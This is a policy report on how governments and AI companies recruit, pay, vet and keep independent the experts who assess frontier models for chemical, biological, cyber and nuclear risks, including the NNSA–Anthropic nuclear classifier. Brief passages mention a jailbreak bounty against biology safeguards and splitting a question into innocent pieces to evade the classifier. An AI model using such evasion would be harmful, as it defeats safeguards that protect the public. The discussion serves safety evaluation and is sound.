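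The British AI Security Institute also recruits people before it has a job for them. Scientists and engineers of any seniority can send in a CV through the *Expression of Interest* for its Chem Bio team, and the institute contacts them if a suitable post comes up. It wants chemists, biologists, biosecurity specialists, experiment designers and machine-learning researchers. It may use AI tools to summarise and help rank applications, but people make the decisions. Recruits get access to several companies' models before release, and the institute sponsors them through the vetting they need, so a university chemist with no security background can apply. This method costs the institute very little, but it depends on that chemist having heard of the institute and being willing to leave a university job.

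US federal agencies can use direct-hire authority for occupations where candidates are in short supply. Under this authority, CAISI could appoint a qualified person without ranking all the applicants against each other, but only if it had a vacancy. On 30 September 2026, the careers page of the centre, by then called CAISSI, showed that none of its six teams was hiring, including Chem/Bio and Cyber. In May it had still been looking for a biologist. It offers one other route, a research associateship run through the National Academies with intakes in February and August, but this is with the team that studies how AI systems perform in everyday use. The centre gives no reason for the lack of vacancies. Its small budget could never have paid for many specialists, and for now it will have to rely heavily on the taskforce.

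### The move in-house

Meanwhile, companies have been hiring. By mid-2025 Anthropic was advertising for a permanent team to test its models for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. In March 2026 it was looking for a chemical weapons and explosives specialist, and Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that OpenAI was advertising a similar job. In April DeepMind's job board listed openings for a chemist and a nuclear engineer. In July Anthropic advertised 32 openings, and OpenAI was seeking a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

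A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that the job titles name the exact harm because this is necessary to attract the right candidates. Such titles probably work better than "safety researcher", which a munitions engineer would overlook. The count of 32 refers to vacancies, not people, and includes enforcement jobs, which differ from assessing a model before release. Axios also concluded that talent was "flocking" to companies instead of government. CAISI's empty vacancy list is consistent with that, though job advertisements can't show where people went.

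Some in-house jobs are temporary. Google DeepMind's *Chemist* post was for 12 months, and the nuclear engineer's was for two years. The chemist needed a PhD in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of further research or the equivalent, a record of publishing as first author, and a thorough knowledge of the treaties on chemical weapons. Google DeepMind would accept classified or internal reports in place of publications from candidates with a national security background. This could make a big difference, since a defence chemist's best work may never appear in a journal.

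The chemist would also brief the executives who decide whether to release a model, while an invited tester has no such role and can't be sure that anyone will read the report. A full-time employee also has more time, working as many hours in about a month as Anthropic's outside biosecurity experts did in six months of 2023, and already knows how the model tends to behave when the next version arrives. Ahmad and colleagues add that a company's own team can start earlier and can test things that would be legally or commercially awkward to show outsiders. They also acknowledge that large outside campaigns are expensive and take a lot of staff time.

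Even so, a few employees can't cover every speciality. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge their answers correctly, which suggests a need for specialists too narrow for any company to want to employ all year. OpenAI seems to agree, since its biosafety specialist has to find new outside experts and guide their work as well as test models directly. Hiring in-house may therefore change who invites outside experts more than it reduces how many are invited. That is an improvement, because a biologist is more likely than a machine-learning engineer to know which other biologist to ask.

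### Finding hackers and finding biologists

Security specialists can prove their skill publicly and legally by entering hacking competitions, in which teams race to break into systems built for the purpose, and by earning bug bounties for reporting flaws. Penetration-testing firms, which attack a client's systems under contract, employ thousands of these specialists. A recruiter with no contacts can start from a leaderboard or contact a firm.

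OpenAI has hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its own corporate and cloud systems. This work protects the company and doesn't measure what its models can do, but the people who do it have much the same training as those who test models. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported that OpenAI also planned to hire red-teaming organisations to test its systems, and to set up a trusted-partner scheme for groups it knows. Cyber testers also need to understand how AI agents behave, which a leaderboard can't show. OpenAI noted that the CAISI team that examined ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. The team had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

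Biology has no equivalent of the leaderboard, because a contest in making pathogens would be a crime. Recruiters can check degrees and publications, but these don't show whether someone can think like an attacker or keep their findings confidential. Personal recommendations give some evidence of both, so recruiters rely on people they know and on those people's contacts. OpenAI recruited this way for GPT-4 and still does in part for its biology bounty. In July 2026, a Google DeepMind vacancy for someone to lead its threat modelling on CBRN weapons appeared on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to choose careers by how much good they can do, and many of its members worry about engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

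Advertising where people interested in AI risk will see it is sensible, since some of them are well qualified. But it means that people who already think the danger is serious are more likely to see the vacancy than a hospital microbiologist who has never thought much about it and might be harder to convince. It isn't clear how much this affects the experts' judgements. Companies could reduce the problem cheaply by also advertising through microbiology and chemistry societies and biosafety officers' associations. The EU Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search, but such a call will reach new people only if it appears somewhere they look.

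## Pay, staff losses and independence

Advertising government vacancies more widely would reach more biologists, but the pay could still deter them. Governments and AI companies recruit many of the same people, and the companies usually offer far higher salaries.

### What the jobs pay

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, hires offensive security researchers to work with government partners in studying AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) is a post for a biologist who can program. Its *Threat Intelligence Manager, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives and Advanced Weapons* leads investigations into people who try to misuse the company's models for weapons. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* sets the rules for how models handle chemical and biological questions, and its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity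 Risks* builds protections against hackers.

| Employer | Post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Offensive security researcher | £45,505–£51,465 (about $61,000–$68,000) |
| AI Security Institute | Virologist | £65,000–£145,000 (about $86,000–$193,000) |
| CAISI | Biologist | $121,785–$197,200 |
| Anthropic | Chemical weapons and explosives policy manager | $245,000–$285,000 |
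| Anthropic | Biological safety scientist | $300,000–$320,000 |
| Anthropic | Threat intelligence manager, weapons | $375,000–$455,000 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological policy manager | $207,000–$295,000 |
| OpenAI, as reported by Axios | Biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Cyber risk researcher | $380,000–$500,000 plus equity |

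The conversions use $1.33 to the pound. This rate is implied by The Indian Express's copy of *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which gives the British institute's £360 million of funding as about $480 million.

The British institute pays a modest base salary plus a technical allowance. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the allowance makes up nearly half of the £145,000 total. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary alone into a pension. At the top level that is about £21,600, or 15% of total pay.

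The Turing Institute pays much less for a two-year contract, even though applicants must be eligible for the highest level of British vetting in use here. Other posts in its defence programme pay up to £61,000.

Companies pay more for machine-learning experience than for domain knowledge. OpenAI's salary range starts at $158,400 for its experienced biosafety specialist and at $380,000 for its cyber risk researcher. The researcher needs experience in deep learning and in building safeguards at scale, but OpenAI lists a background in cybersecurity only as "nice to have". The US government pays the two kinds of expert about the same. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for a CAISI AI research scientist in December 2025, about 1% less than CAISI later offered the biologist. On these figures, CAISI should have more trouble keeping its machine-learning staff than its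 biologists.

### Paying for part of an expert's time

Developers and test builders pay part-time experts by the hour, by the question or through prizes. GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, paid contributors about $95 an hour on average. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past its biology safeguards on all ten test questions. Such a prize can cost a company less than a month of a researcher's salary, and most entrants get nothing.

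These sums compare well with academic pay. The US National Institutes of Health set its 2024 stipend for a new postdoctoral researcher at $61,008, about $29 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. GPQA's rate was more than three times that, and even the bottom of CAISI's range is double the stipend. A young academic biologist could therefore get a large rise by joining the government.

Part-time experts often help set an expert baseline, the score that human experts get on the same test as the model. The baseline for ABC-Bench, a biology test for AI agents, took about 175 hours of expert time, or roughly 22 eight-hour days. The cost of that time depends on who does the work.

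| Hourly rate | Eight-hour day | 175 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $95, GPQA's average | $760 | $16,625 |
| $150, roughly the hourly equivalent of an Anthropic biologist's salary | $1,200 | $26,250 |
| $300, an assumed rate for a senior consultant | $2,400 | $52,500 |

A government institute could afford fees on this scale. The most expensive option would take about 0.5 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget, and the institute could compare later models with the same baseline. The salaries of the people who design the test, run it and interpret the results would cost far more. An evaluator who saves $36,000 by using recent graduates instead of senior specialists will probably get a lower human score, which would make the model look more expert than it is.

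### Whether people are leaving government

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that recruiting for government was difficult, especially recruiting testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

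Such a tour might end with a move to a company for higher pay. A biologist at the top of CAISI's range would earn at least 52% more as Anthropic's biological scientist, and her manager couldn't match the offer because CAISI's range stops at $197,200. She would also have experience of evaluating models by then, which OpenAI counts in an applicant's favour. The government would have given her that experience, but a company would get most of the benefit. However, the bottom of OpenAI's biosafety range is below the top of CAISI's, so a senior federal biologist who moved there could take a cut in base salary, with equity as compensation.

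That explains why people might leave, but showing that they are leaving is much harder. Axios's claim that talent is "flocking" to companies rests on vacancies and salaries, with no count of people who moved. CAISI's use of direct-hire authority for its biologist is evidence that the government struggles to attract specialists, not that it is losing them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published in November, reported departures from the centre but not how many people left or where they went.

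Some of the best-documented losses were unrelated to pay. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*, House Democrats counted nearly 1,000 employees at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, whom the administration had fired, sidelined or pushed out. Those cuts probably removed more security expertise from the government than AI companies could have by hiring from its tiny testing centre. The nominee to lead CISA comes from Palantir, a software company.

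Two cases from Britain offer some evidence against the claim that experts are rushing to the companies, though they can't settle the question. The AI Security Institute drew its roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to the Indian Express, one of them, the Harvard-educated computer scientist Xander Davies, chose to lead a red team at the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He has the kind of skill that companies pay most for. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, cited personal circumstances when she stepped back in September 2026. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

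People don't always move between companies for money either. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported that at least two senior OpenAI employees resigned on principle after the company's deal with the Pentagon. People who care about preventing harm may accept lower pay to work for a public body if it looks stable and lets them do serious work.

The evidence so far suggests that companies are outbidding governments for new recruits, but nobody has shown that they are hiring away most of the government's domain experts. A count of leavers by field and destination would show whether they are, and both institutes could publish one without revealing anything sensitive.

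### CAISSI's budget and leadership

CAISSI is in a weak position to offer stability. It gets $10 million a year, the same as in the two previous fiscal years, while the models it tests have become far more capable. Mint's *AI oversight* gave the British institute's budget as about £66 million ($88 million), so CAISSI's budget is closer to a ninth of that than to the eighth AP reported. CAISSI's entire budget would employ about 50 biologists at the top of its pay range, leaving nothing for computers or laboratory work.

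A bill to put the centre into law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum as an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would require. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported him.

More money wouldn't solve the leadership problem. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. But in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official said only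 that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director, and there was still no permanent director in November.

Burns's removal could also discourage specialists from taking jobs other than director. Most people who have tested advanced models did so at or for a handful of companies. If a past job at one of those companies can end an appointment within days, these specialists have another reason to stay where they are.

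### When the developer chooses the assessor

Suspicion of people with company ties comes from a serious argument about independence, which also applies to experts whom companies hire or invite. It has four premises:

- The developer chooses who assesses its model and can stop using them.
- The developer pays them, or provides something else they need, such as early access.
- The developer briefs them, deciding which version they test, for how long and what they may publish.
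- People who depend on a client tend to reach conclusions the client can live with, often without noticing.

If all four conditions hold, findings will tend to favor the developer. The one about choice is largely true of outside evaluators. AP noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms but can limit their access and stop using them.

Payment threatens some evaluators' independence more than others'. A professor who earns $3,800 for 40 hours of testing at GPQA's rate can easily afford to annoy the company and lose the work, but a small firm with three developers as clients can't afford to lose one. An employee with equity may be under the most financial pressure, because a finding that delays a product could reduce the value of her shares.

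How a developer sets up an assessment can bias the result even when the assessor is honest. If a developer gives a biologist two days with a model that refuses most questions, she will truthfully report that it gave her little help. Readers of her conclusion need to know about the time limit and the refusals.

Good evidence from outside AI supports the last premise. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Bias is harder to catch in AI assessment, because two good biologists may honestly disagree about how far a chatbot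 would help a beginner, whereas an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

It also isn't obvious which finding a developer would prefer. Finding that a product is safe usually helps the developer sell it. But Axios observed that Anthropic has drawn more criticism than any other AI company for being too alarmist, and a sceptic could suspect that worrying results suit its public image.

Defenders of the current arrangements argue that evaluation firms must protect their reputations, because a firm that excused a dangerous model would lose the trust that makes its approval valuable. This check works best in cybersecurity, where outsiders may soon find an attack the evaluator missed. It is much weaker in biology, where a mistaken finding of "no uplift" might never come to light, or might do so only after an attack.

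Pooled funding, as in Gujarat, would go further. Developers or taxpayers could pay into a fund that assigned assessors to models. Assessors' next contracts would then no longer depend on their findings, but they would still need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The source of the money also matters. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a Biden White House adviser and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Some people called that a conflict of interest. The case concerned policy work, not model testing, but nonprofit assessors could face the same question about their donors.

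A cheaper option is to require developers to disclose who chose the assessors, what they received, which version they tested, how many hours they had and whether the company could edit their report. None of this would help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to withhold it. Readers could then decide how far to discount a finding, though disclosure wouldn't make the assessors any more independent.

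CAISI's biologist must file a confidential financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and again every year. This conflict-of-interest check lets the agency keep staff who own shares in a developer away from that developer's models. The form can't show whether someone hopes to work for the developer later. Given the salaries above, the prospect of a job there may be a bigger temptation than the shares. A waiting period before officials could join a company whose models they had tested would help, but it would also put off the recruits CAISI finds hardest to attract.

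### When the government does

A publicly funded assessor depends on the government instead of the developer. The same concern about independence applies, because an administration can choose the director, set the budget and decide what the staff work on.

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited the same two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. AP then reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

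Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because closer contact with the president's advisers would give the centre's findings more influence and the advisers more chance to change them. The lack of a formal reporting line is a problem, because Congress could otherwise at least ask who had seen a draft and what they had changed. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders have little to compare with what the White House says.

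A government can be biased against a developer as well as in its favour. According to Financial Express, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026 after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A damaging test result for Anthropic would have been convenient for the government then. There is no sign that anyone at CAISI produced one for that purpose, but its scientists would have struggled to prove that a harsh finding was based only on scientific evidence.

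Britain's AI Security Institute is less independent than its reputation suggests. It is a directorate of a government department, and until September its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In November its directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. In January the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that Anthropic is helping to build a government assistant for job seekers and that Meta has provided $1 million for AI fellows in government (*Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*). Ministers therefore have reasons to stay on good terms with companies the institute examines.

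The British institute's record is some evidence of its independence. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it publishes its research, so other scientists can check for favouritism. CAISI's critics could reasonably ask the same of CAISI. Making CAISI permanent in law, as Obernolte proposes, would make it harder to abolish, but its next director could still be removed within a week unless the law protected that post too.

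## Security clearances and citizenship rules

Besides low pay, the need for a security clearance is an obstacle to government work. Much of what a weapons specialist would assess is secret, and she can see it only with a clearance, which is a government's formal decision that it can trust her with secrets up to a given level. Officials check her past, finances and associates but not her knowledge of chemistry, so a clearance is not evidence of expertise.

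Assessors need clearances partly to read threat intelligence. An analyst who has seen reports of what a terrorist group tried, and where it failed, can base a threat model on evidence rather than imagination. When the AI Security Institute advertised for a virologist in 2026, it expected its Chem Bio team to work more closely with the security services than ever before. Assessors also need clearances to access weapons knowledge that governments have never published, especially in nuclear work. A physicist without that knowledge can tell whether a model's answer is plausible, but perhaps not whether it is right.

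Testing may have to take place on a classified network. A question that reveals which detail of a weapon matters is itself classified, so testers cannot type it into an ordinary chatbot.

### The British levels

The British government classifies information by the harm a leak could do. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, most government information is OFFICIAL, a leak of SECRET material could threaten someone's life or damage the country's security, and a leak of TOP SECRET material could do exceptionally grave damage. *National security vetting*, the government's guide, sets out who needs which clearance. The four that matter most here are the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV).

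| Level | What it allows | Main checks | Review for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | OFFICIAL material; in exceptional cases, supervised access to SECRET | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None, as it is not a formal clearance |
| CTC | Work near public figures or sites at risk of attack, or with information useful to terrorists | BPSS checks, a security questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | After 10 years |
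| SC | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | CTC checks and credit history | After 10 years |
| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any access to its "codeword" material | SC checks, a full review of finances, a long interview, interviews with referees | After 7 years |

Individuals can't apply for a British security clearance on their own. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the guidance for applicants from the agency that runs the checks (UKSV), explains that a sponsor, usually the employer, must first confirm that the job requires one. The sponsoring authority then owns the clearance. A retired weapons chemist or a university scientist therefore has to find the job or consultancy work before getting cleared.

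The process is also demanding enough that a scientist with a permanent university post might reasonably decide not to apply. A DV interview usually lasts about three hours and covers loyalty, family, money, past drug use, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. UKSV advises applicants not to resign from their current job until the clearance comes through. An outside candidate who fails may never learn why and, unlike existing staff, generally has no right of appeal.

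According to *SC*, the government's guidance pack for people going through the Security Check, officials can attach restrictions to a clearance or schedule an interim review of a particular risk, usually after 18 months to two years.

### How long people wait

UK security vetting was badly delayed in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UK Security Vetting (UKSV) processed only 7% of Developed Vetting (DV) clearances within its 95-day target that April, and 15% of Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) clearances within its 25-day target that September. By November, the figures had risen to 54% for DV and 36% for CTC and SC.

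Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said in a written answer to Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, that the agency now consistently meets its targets. If those targets haven't changed, a Security Check (SC) should typically take about a month and Developed Vetting (DV) three or four months, though the Institute for Government still warns that DV can take more than six. Outsiders can't check how common that is, because Jarvis (2026) declined to release detailed figures in another written answer, *Defence*, citing security.

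ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reported official US figures of 227 days for Top Secret clearances and 156 days for Secret clearances in the last three months of 2025. Those figures cover contractors' employees and leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many scientists with complicated foreign careers. An AI developer can release more than one new model in the time a Top Secret case takes.

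### Two years' residence, or five, or ten

The AI Security Institute publishes two different UK residency requirements for SC. Its virologist advertisement says candidates should normally have been resident for the past five years, but its general careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, gives "2+ years" for both CTC and SC. Both sources give about ten years for DV.

The Cabinet Office's policy, *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), sets no fixed residence period for any clearance level. Under the policy, people need to have lived in Britain long enough for meaningful checks, which may mean three to ten years depending on the level, but a lack of residence is "not necessarily a bar". Officials must consider which checks they can carry out and whether the results give them enough assurance.

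Five years of living in Britain is best read as the usual expectation for SC. The defence contractor Babcock's *Nationality & Security* lists three years for BPSS, five for SC and ten for DV. The institute's two-year figure is below the Cabinet Office's range, so it probably reflects cases in which officials have been flexible. An applicant who has lived in Britain for three years should still apply and ask, but shouldn't count on being cleared.

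### American levels and the citizenship rule

The main American levels, Secret and Top Secret, also depend on how much damage a leak could do. TS/SCI is a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments to protect their sources and methods. The Energy Department's own Q clearance covers Top Secret material and the nuclear weapons information that US law calls Restricted Data. As in Britain, an agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the applicant.

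The two countries differ most on citizenship. Only US citizens can hold full American clearances. Agencies can occasionally give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to specific classified information, but this is not a career route. CAISSI goes further by requiring citizenship for all jobs, and its careers page lists no exception for staff who would never see classified information.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, which allow Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* states that relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals. The agency does ask about nationality and overseas connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with Britain.

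On its application form for the virologist job, the institute asks whether the candidate is a citizen of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The institute gives no reason for the question, but the reason may be that a recruit from outside the alliance couldn't see some of the intelligence the allies share.

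The countries also differ on whether an applicant must already hold a clearance. Under British policy, employers shouldn't expect this unless a post is short-term and urgent. CAISI expected it for its biologist and for a specialist in offensive cyber. In the cyber notice, NIST explained that the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence", because the specialist would compare what AI models can do with the tactics of real adversaries.

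That is a real need, and waiting most of a year to fill it would do harm. But NIST was already short of candidates for both posts, and accepting only people who held one of the government's highest clearances must have made the shortage worse.

### Three candidates

A British virologist returning after ten years at a university in Singapore would have no nationality problem in Britain, but she would have no recent UK residence. Even for the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), she would have to account for her time abroad and might need a police certificate from Singapore. For Security Check (SC) clearance, officials can check the criminal and security records of relevant foreign countries if they consider it necessary, so ten years abroad is much less of a problem if the country answers such requests.

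Her sponsor could also argue her case. Babcock tells applicants that a business case to UKSV may make up for a gap in residence, and gives a year abroad at university as an example, but ten years is a much bigger gap. She might get SC, perhaps with restrictions. DV looks unlikely for some time, which would rule her out of the institute's virologist post, although she closely fits its description. The institute could still give her a role that needs no vetting, but she couldn't work for CAISSI in any role.

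An Indian chemist who has lived in London for six years is better placed in Britain than the virologist. She meets the residence expectation for SC on either of the institute's figures. She can apply for technical posts and, as a Commonwealth citizen, for non-technical ones. She would normally have to wait another four years for a post that needs DV. Officials would look at her ties to India, but the published rules don't exclude her because of them. CAISI would exclude her unless she became a US citizen, however long she had lived in the United States.

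An American microbiology professor who has never held a clearance meets CAISSI's citizenship rule, but he couldn't have applied for the biologist post in May 2026 because it required a clearance. He can't get one on his own, since an employer has to sponsor him. He would first have to find a national laboratory or defence contractor that wanted him for another job, wait seven months or more for the clearance, and then watch for a CAISSI vacancy. Few professors would do that. An AI company could hire him within a week for work that involves no government secrets.

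Britain wouldn't reject him for lacking a clearance, and the institute could sponsor his visa. But because he hasn't lived in Britain, he would probably have to start in a role that doesn't require vetting and wait some years for Security Check (SC) clearance.

### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

If most experts can't see classified information, people with clearances could perhaps pass on something useful that isn't classified. The fullest public example comes from nuclear weapons, the field where knowledge is hardest to share.

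In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red teaming Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The two organisations kept the testing quiet until November 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that it was taking place in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been used in one before. Amazon's cloud business helped prepare Claude for government use. The pilot ran until February 2025 and later covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't disclose what the testers found.

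After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA began work on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. They wanted it to pick out conversations about developing nuclear weapons and ignore those about reactors, medicine or arms policy. According to Anthropic, neither side could share the obvious material for building it, because NNSA couldn't hand over classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

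NNSA's experts used what they had learned from red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To avoid using real users' words, it then generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless, from examples NNSA provided. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

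In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those figures are good, but they are less reassuring about false alarms than they look. If the classifier made no mistakes on harmless prompts and missed 5.2% of the worrying ones, an overall error rate of 3.8% implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a perfect score on 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Worrying conversations are much rarer in real traffic. Among 100,000 conversations that mention nuclear matters, ten might be worrying. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then produce about 1,000 false flags alongside nine or ten real ones.

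The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of real Claude traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. An AI system that summarises many flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is fair evidence that it works in live use, but the red teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, probably much like the synthetic prompts. A patient attacker who split a question into innocent-looking pieces would be a harder test.

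The classifier relies on indicators that NNSA could share, so if the best sign of a serious weapons project is classified, it isn't on the list of indicators, and refining the classifier can't fix that. Still, Anthropic's engineers needed no access to weapons designs, and NNSA's experts didn't have to become machine-learning engineers. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

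### The dispute of 2026

The partnership soon ran into trouble over an unrelated dispute. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

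In early March, NNSA said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. This put the nuclear work in doubt but did not cancel it. The order gave Anthropic no reason to switch off the classifier, which runs on the company's own traffic. But Anthropic could lose NNSA's help with red teaming newer Claude models in a secret environment, updating the indicators, and checking the classifier's labels as people found new ways to ask. Without that help, a classifier built for the models of 2025 would become less useful with each new model.

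Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have covered Amazon, a military contractor that had helped prepare Claude for the secret environment, so the order threatened the test site as well as the testers. A developer planning a similar partnership now has to consider that a dispute with a different department could end it.

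### Classified testing for more companies

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow classified testing. Edwards reported that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's plan for AI. In a classified environment, the TRAINS Taskforce's weapons specialists can ask questions they could not put to a public chatbot.

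The companies' own staff may then be unable to see the questions that exposed a problem. One remedy is for developers to employ people with clearances. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that researchers with clearances would advise on nuclear security uses of its models at the national laboratories. That agreement was mainly about using AI, not testing it, but the same researchers could presumably hear a classified warning and work out what to change. The other remedy is to write down what can be shared, as NNSA did.

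NNSA may also soon have better places to run such tests. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up, again with Amazon, the first cloud system authorised across the agency for secret nuclear weapons data. It plans to do scientific AI work there, but didn't mention testing commercial models.

### Where a clearance is worth the cost

The case for clearances is strongest in nuclear work, because an assessor without one lacks much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers. It is also strong for anyone judging whether a cyber test resembles what a hostile state's hackers do. Intelligence on chemical and biological plots is valuable too, but only some of a team's experts need to read it.

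In biology, much of the scarce knowledge is bench skill, which no government classifies. Excluding foreigners from work that relies on it loses a lot of expertise for very little security, at least while the questions are harmless. CAISSI's rule seems hard to justify for those jobs. The rule for its lead biologist is easier to defend, because that person would coordinate with security agencies and the team is small, so someone on it has to be able to attend secret meetings.

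Vetting can also narrow the range of people who apply. The Institute for Government notes that a parliamentary committee criticised DV as harmful to diversity in the intelligence agencies, partly because applicants didn't understand what it involved. The committee found that most vetting officers were "still white, male, and middle-aged". UKSV has since published videos and guidance explaining the process. For AI assessment, a narrow pool of applicants is a practical problem as well as an unfair one, because people with experience of laboratories and suppliers in other countries know things about how an attacker there might work that a lifelong resident of London or Washington may not.

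Britain's staged approach seems better for most posts. The institute makes the virologist's appointment conditional on SC and then puts her through DV, which suggests she can start useful work before the longer check is finished. CAISI could have done something similar. If it had chosen and sponsored an uncleared American biologist on the day its notice appeared in May, her Top Secret clearance would have come through in mid-December, based on the 227-day figure, though access to compartmented intelligence might have taken longer. She could have spent those months designing harmless proxy tasks while an official borrowed from the taskforce attended the secret meetings.

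## Export controls and secrecy law

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods or knowledge can be shared with foreigners, and they mostly cover unclassified knowledge. An American biologist without a security clearance can therefore break the law by explaining a laboratory method to a foreign colleague at the next desk. US law on nuclear weapons goes further and can treat an idea as secret even if a physicist worked it out alone from library books.

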